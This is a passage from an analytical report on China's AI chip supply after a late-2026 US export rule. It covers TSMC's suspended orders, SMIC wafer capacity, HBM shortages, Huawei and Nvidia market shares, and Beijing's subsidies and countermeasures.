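Chinese factories do not have wafers to spare for the designers whom TSMC and Samsung have turned away, even though HBM supply limits Huawei's output of AI processors. Phone chips are a large part of the reason. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. If it needs 30 million Kirin processors a year, with about 450 on a wafer and 70 per cent working, these take up around 8,000 wafers a month. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s of 2026 need another 4,500 a month at a yield of 35 per cent. If Nikkei's figure is right, Huawei uses more than 60 per cent of China's advanced wafers even before it starts stockpiling dies for when more memory arrives.

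Many chip designers were already waiting for SMIC's 7nm capacity in summer. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) considered this capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Lin Meibing told the Economic Observer that by late November Chinese factories had allocated nearly all their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that substantial new capacity would come only in the second half. The newspaper's source close to the AI chip makers expects Huawei to deliver most of the Chinese AI processors in 2027, followed by Alibaba's T-Head, and the other designers to deliver the rest.

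However, fewer orders may return to China than the November rule suggests. The Economic Observer reports that Chinese designers can ask BIS in advance to classify a particular chip, and that a foreign foundry can keep making the chip if BIS finds that it is not controlled. ASR Microelectronics, which designs wireless chips, denied on 19 November that TSMC had stopped supplying it at 12 nanometres and below, and said that chips with a BIS classification could go ahead as normal. SigmaStar, which makes chips for security cameras, said that all its advanced chips already had a classification. Both companies were trying to reassure investors, but a listed company would take a considerable risk by inventing such a specific claim.

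The designers that need a new factory are therefore mainly those that had relied on the transistor count, including makers of high-end phone processors, and those with new products that BIS has not classified. These designers could still take up a lot of capacity. MediaTek's Helio G99, a processor for cheap phones, measures only 29 square millimetres, so more than 2,300 fit on a wafer. If a Chinese designer moved production of 50 million chips of this size a year to a 7-nanometre-class process in China, it would need about 2,000 wafers a month. The same wafers could provide dies for almost half a million Ascend 950s a year, if there were memory for them.

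Zhao said SMIC had slowed its engineering and research wafers to meet urgent orders. A foundry normally reserves about 5 per cent of its capacity for such work, according to an industry source cited by the Economic Observer. The slowdown makes it especially hard for designers arriving from TSMC to get started, because they need test wafers first and may have to wait for them even if SMIC has promised them production capacity later.

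Designers that moved earlier are in a better position. MetaX has largely completed a Chinese supply chain for its C600 processors, the newspaper's source said. Biren, which had to leave TSMC in 2023, now buys both manufacturing and packaging in China, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame also said they were working with Chinese suppliers and operating normally, but neither they nor Biren said how many wafers they had secured.

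Foundries can choose among these customers, and the Economic Observer expects them to favour large ones and high-margin products. This helps Huawei and Alibaba most. A small AI chip designer could pay well for wafers but would also have to compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory. A maker of car or television chips does not need HBM, but it probably cannot pay as much per wafer.

### Lasting shortage or fast growth

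Zhao expects supplies for AI chips to remain tight through 2027 and memory supply to catch up with demand in the middle or at the end of 2028. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, thinks China's shortage of computing power will be worst in 2027 and 2028. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

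Epoch AI makes the most detailed case for a lasting gap between Huawei and Nvidia. It estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it could produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided would raise that figure to about 11 per cent. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion.

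SemiAnalysis was much more optimistic in 2025. It wrote that China could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them, and that the country was on track to meet large domestic demand. Industry observers cited in the state-run Global Times expect much greater breakthroughs over the next three years (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Investors seem to share some of this optimism. Shares in Chinese makers of chip equipment, packaging and memory had risen strongly by 1 December, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

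The two detailed forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because SemiAnalysis was counting computing dies, while Epoch AI counts finished processors. A factory can make millions of dies that can't be used until there is memory to go with them. Epoch AI also takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis.

The main disagreement about wafers is over how many China makes now and how quickly it can add more. If China met the target of 100,000 wafers a month reported by Nikkei and used half for AI processors, it could make about 12 million Ascend 950s a year at a yield of 35 per cent. Equipping them all would take almost 40 times the HBM that Chinese companies are likely to supply for processors in 2026. The wafer target therefore matters much less for AI than CXMT's progress in HBM over the next two years.

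Half of Huawei's 2026 processor output does not use HBM, and better software might let operators do more work on such chips. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 leaves out processors like the 950PR, which is the strongest reason to think the forecast could be too low. But Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not include another processor like the 950PR, and processors with slow memory are poorly suited to AI agents.

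Forecasters also differ in what they compare Chinese output with. Huawei's production is likely to nearly double, from about 800,000 processors in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. But Nvidia's production is growing too, and its chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI modelled a scenario for 2030 that is very favourable to Huawei, in which China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

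For the next two years, the case for a shortage is considerably stronger. Machines that SMIC orders now will mostly arrive in 2028, the foreign HBM is running out, and companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad will want more Chinese ones. Given time and priority, Chinese factories can probably make many of the phone and car chips that TSMC has stopped making. Replacing the computing power that Chinese companies got from Nvidia is a much larger task and depends mostly on how quickly CXMT learns to make HBM.

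## Beijing's effort to replace Nvidia and its response to the rule

In 2014, eight years before the US restricted AI chips, the Chinese government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies to build a domestic industry. The government added a second fund in 2019 and a third in 2024. Since 2025 it has also tried to shift demand to Chinese processors by making them cheaper to run and Nvidia's harder to buy.

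| Instrument | Date | Amount or requirement |
|---|---|---|
| First Big Fund | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan |
| Second Big Fund | 2019 | 204 billion yuan |
| Third Big Fund | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) |
| Tax exemption for chip factories | 2020 | Up to ten years without corporate income tax, at 28 nm or below |
| Electricity subsidies | Reported November 2025 | Up to half off power bills for some data centres using Chinese chips |
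| State-funded data centres | Reported November 2025 | No foreign AI chips in new projects |
| Equipment for new chip production lines | Reported December 2025 | At least half must be Chinese |
| Preference in government purchasing | January 2026 | 20 per cent price advantage for products made in China |
| Nvidia imports | 2026 | Government approval, even for chips the US allows |

The third Big Fund is large by Chinese standards, but it is not much larger than the roughly $41 billion TSMC invested in 2025 alone, and it has to support toolmakers, memory makers and foundries for years. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that officials were considering another 200 to 500 billion yuan in incentives. More funding would still not allow China to buy the EUV machines it lacks.

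The demand measures probably matter more to the designers of AI processors. Reuters reported in November 2025 that data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Beijing did not publish this guidance, so its exceptions are unclear. The electricity subsidies address a practical objection to Chinese processors. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, to produce the same output. If a subsidy halved the power bill, even an operator at the upper end of that range would pay a quarter less for electricity than an unsubsidised H20 operator for the same output.

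Officials have also pressured private companies. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. The import approvals continued this policy in 2026. By the time Trump agreed to sales of the H200, Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic designs, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story.

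### The market share of Chinese designs

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on figures from IDC. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. Both companies' figures imply a total market of about 2 million, so the other shares can be turned into approximate numbers of chips:

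| Designer | Share | Approximate units | Where the chips are made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 | Mostly TSMC |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 | Chinese factories, plus any remaining stock of TSMC dies |
| Alibaba's T-Head | 7% | 140,000 | Reportedly a Chinese factory |
| Cambricon | 5% | 100,000 | Probably Chinese factories |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | 4% | 80,000 | At least some at Samsung |
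| Hygon | 3% | 60,000 | Undisclosed |
| All others | 19% | 380,000 | Mixed or unknown |

The five named Chinese designers have a combined share of 47 per cent. IDC tracks six more, so the total Chinese share must be between 47 and 66 per cent. The headline of Li's July DIGITIMES article, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026), fits that range. Huang has said that Nvidia held about 95 per cent before the controls. Even if that figure is too high, Chinese designers' share has grown a great deal in four years.

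Huawei's growth offset at most about half of Nvidia's decline. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer processors than in the first half of 2025, while Huawei shipped at most about 270,000 more. Other designers filled some of the gap, as nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers increased their shipments.

These figures count chips without adjusting for computing power. IDC does not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report. If all 678,000 had been H200s, they would have had at least one and a half times the computing power of Huawei's shipments. If all had been H20s, with a TPP of 2,368 each, they would have had the computing power of only about 100,000 H200s, perhaps a third of Huawei's total. Neither extreme is likely. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that very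 few H200s had arrived, so IDC must have counted many weaker chips, or chips that reached China without a licence.

Market share is also a poor measure of self-reliance, because it rises when Nvidia's sales fall. If Nvidia had shipped nothing in the first half of 2026, the share of Chinese designs would have been at least 71 per cent without any extra Chinese chips. China could likewise reach the 90 per cent share forecast in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* and still be short of computing power. The IDC figures also leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

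### Chinese designs from foreign factories

IDC counts Baidu's Kunlun processors as Chinese because a Chinese company designs them, although the Financial Times named Samsung as a supplier. Chinese customs would treat a Kunlun made in one of Samsung's Korean factories as a Korean chip. In April 2025, when Beijing raised tariffs on American goods, the China Semiconductor Industry Association told its members that a chip's country of origin for customs is the place where its wafer was made.

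A state-funded data centre that replaced Nvidia processors with these would have depended less on an American designer, but would still have needed a foreign foundry that obeys US law. The purchasing preference that began in January 2026 favours chips made in China, so it gives designers a reason to move production there. Reuters also described the chips required in state-funded data centres as domestically made, but the reports do not explain whether officials check where the wafers are made.

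The Straits Times says TSMC's suspension complicates Beijing's efforts to find alternatives to Nvidia. Judging by market share, the direct effect on AI processors appears small. Kunlunxin had 4 per cent of the market, and Samsung may have made only some of its chips. Some of the smaller designers probably used foreign foundries too, but Huawei and Cambricon had lost lawful access to them years earlier and had already moved most of their production.

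An estimate in computing power gives a similar result. If Samsung made all of Kunlunxin's chips, about 160,000 a year, and each was just below the 1,600 TPP limit, together they would equal about 16,000 H200s. ByteDance's most ambitious reported plan would add the equivalent of about 35,000 more. The combined total is about 6 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 production. Unknown orders at TSMC could raise this share, but they would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

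China's indirect dependence on foreign companies is much greater. Huawei's 910C uses foreign HBM and may contain TSMC dies obtained through Sophgo, yet IDC counts each one as Chinese. Chinese factories still use Dutch, Japanese and American machines. China has gone a long way towards replacing Nvidia as a designer, but has made much less progress in replacing the foreign companies that supply its own designers and factories.

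### Beijing's response since 16 November

China first responded on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and promised necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry went further and said China would take countermeasures if the US insisted on going its own way. It also accused Washington of departing from a consensus between the two presidents and asked for a return to consultation, according to the English version of its statement in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

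The threat was new. When the US closed another chip "loophole" in June, the commerce ministry's spokesperson only urged Washington to correct its mistake. But both November statements were about remote access to chips and exports through third countries. Neither mentioned foundries, and TSMC told customers about its suspension only after the statements were made.

Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they were friendly in public but that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026). Xi did not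 get the chip rule withdrawn, though analysts in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026) thought he had gained more from the year's meetings than Trump had.

As of 5 December, China is not known to have taken any countermeasure against the rule, and it has not publicly punished TSMC. On 2 December, in remarks carried by the state broadcaster CCTV, the government's Taiwan Affairs Office attacked Taiwan's ruling party over TSMC's plan to invest $22.6 billion in Texas, but did not mention the suspended orders. In October, after Taiwan's economy ministry promised to follow US policy on chip exports, the same office said that outside blockades never held back China's progress and invited Taiwanese chip companies to invest on the mainland, Xinhua reported. China has reason to be careful, because it imported $216 billion of goods from Taiwan in the first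 nine months of 2026, 28 per cent more than a year earlier.

Companies reacted sooner than the government. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia, and Tencent expects a delay to its Hunyuan model, according to Radar Digital. Moonshot lost the contract because of the limits on renting, not because of TSMC's suspension. Investors saw an opportunity for Chinese suppliers and bought shares in makers of chip equipment and memory.

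### China's leverage

China's strongest leverage is in rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, motors and many electronic parts. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, it responded to new US tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks Ford had to close a car factory in Chicago for lack of magnets. In May the US restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions in July after China agreed to speed up its rare-earth exports.

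On 9 October 2025, ten days after Washington issued its ownership rule for the Entity List, China announced much broader rare-earth controls. Under these controls, China would individually review materials used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres and below, which could have affected TSMC. Both sides suspended their measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month. This was the second time in one year that rare earths had helped China get a chip-related restriction removed or suspended.

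Beijing can also respond quickly with smaller measures. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to the US one day after Washington restricted HBM. In August 2026 it took five days to answer a series of US telecoms restrictions and the blacklisting of more than 40 Chinese organisations over alleged forced labour. It tightened controls on drone parts, put six US organisations on a countermeasure list and began a security investigation into imported printers and copiers, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). The commerce ministry called these steps restrained and warned of more if the US added further restrictions.

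The November rule was such a restriction, yet China has not announced a countermeasure in almost three weeks. One likely reason is the trade truce. The US suspension of the ownership rule expires in January, and a Chinese countermeasure now could bring back that rule, which would affect many more Chinese companies than TSMC's suspension does. Rare-earth controls also become somewhat less effective each time China uses them, because they encourage other countries to fund their own mines and refineries.

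Beijing may also mind this rule less than it says. Chinese officials were already discouraging companies from buying Nvidia chips, and a rule that stops Baidu from using Samsung pushes Baidu towards Chinese factories. But this can't fully explain Beijing's response, since the same rule restricts the rented chips on which Chinese developers train their best models.

### Whether controls slow China or speed its self-reliance

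People who think the suspensions will slow Chinese AI point to China's limited chip supply. Chinese factories were almost full before the rule, and Chinese HBM is even scarcer. A designer that can no longer order from Samsung in November 2026 therefore cannot simply buy the same chip in Shanghai. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

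The opposite view is that controls give Chinese factories customers who would otherwise have gone to TSMC. These customers pay for early, expensive wafers and help the factories find out why chips fail. Huang has long argued that the restrictions force American companies to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei (劉, 2026, *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*). Nvidia has billions of dollars of sales at stake, so his opinion needs independent support. Huawei's growing shipments provide some, though Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports also contributed to that growth.

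Huawei's experience after 2020 is the closest precedent, because it too lost access to TSMC. Its revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand to save the brand from the same restrictions. Its phone business shrank to a fraction of its former size. Huawei had no replacement for its best phone chips until August 2023, when it released the Mate 60 Pro with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

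After five years, the results were mixed. Huawei again led China's smartphone market in 2025, and SMIC had learned to make advanced chips for it in volume. But SMIC's newest process, which Huawei used for the Kirin 9030 in 2025, is still about a fifth less dense than the 5-nanometre process TSMC used to make Huawei's Kirin 9000 in 2020. Huawei's AI processors are weaker evidence of self-reliance than they appear, because many contained the TSMC dies that Sophgo had ordered.

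The controls of October 2022 are harder to judge. They restricted both AI chips and the machines for making them, but Nvidia soon sold China slightly modified processors, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Washington did not restrict those chips until October 2023, so the first year is weak evidence of what happens when supply stops.

The controls affected equipment faster. China's spending on chipmaking machines rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI, as factories bought foreign machines while they still could. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, doubled its revenue over the same two years. This is good evidence that controls can speed the growth of domestic suppliers, because they gave factories that had preferred American machines a reason to test Chinese ones.

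Four years after the 2022 controls, Chinese designers probably have more than half of their home market, but Huawei's total output still has only a small fraction of the computing power of Nvidia's. Some of the growth would have happened without the controls, since the first two Big Funds are older. Controls on chips create customers for Chinese factories, but those factories might be further ahead today if controls on machines had not limited what they could buy and therefore what they could make.

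TSMC's suspension will probably slow China slightly over the next year or two by reducing the supply of inference chips and adding orders to factories that are already full. The limits on renting will hurt AI developers more than the suspension in that period. Guaranteed customers help SMIC little while it is turning some away, and state purchasing rules had already guaranteed demand for Chinese AI processors.

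Over five years or more, the suspension is more likely to help Chinese factories. A designer that has spent two years adapting a processor to SMIC's process has little reason to pay for another redesign, even if Washington relaxes the rule. Baidu and Xiaomi would also give SMIC experience with chips that Huawei does not make. The gain will be modest unless Chinese companies also learn to make better lithography machines and much more HBM. Huawei was a larger and more determined customer than any of the companies now looking for a factory, yet after five years of its orders, SMIC had not matched the process that TSMC offered in 2020.
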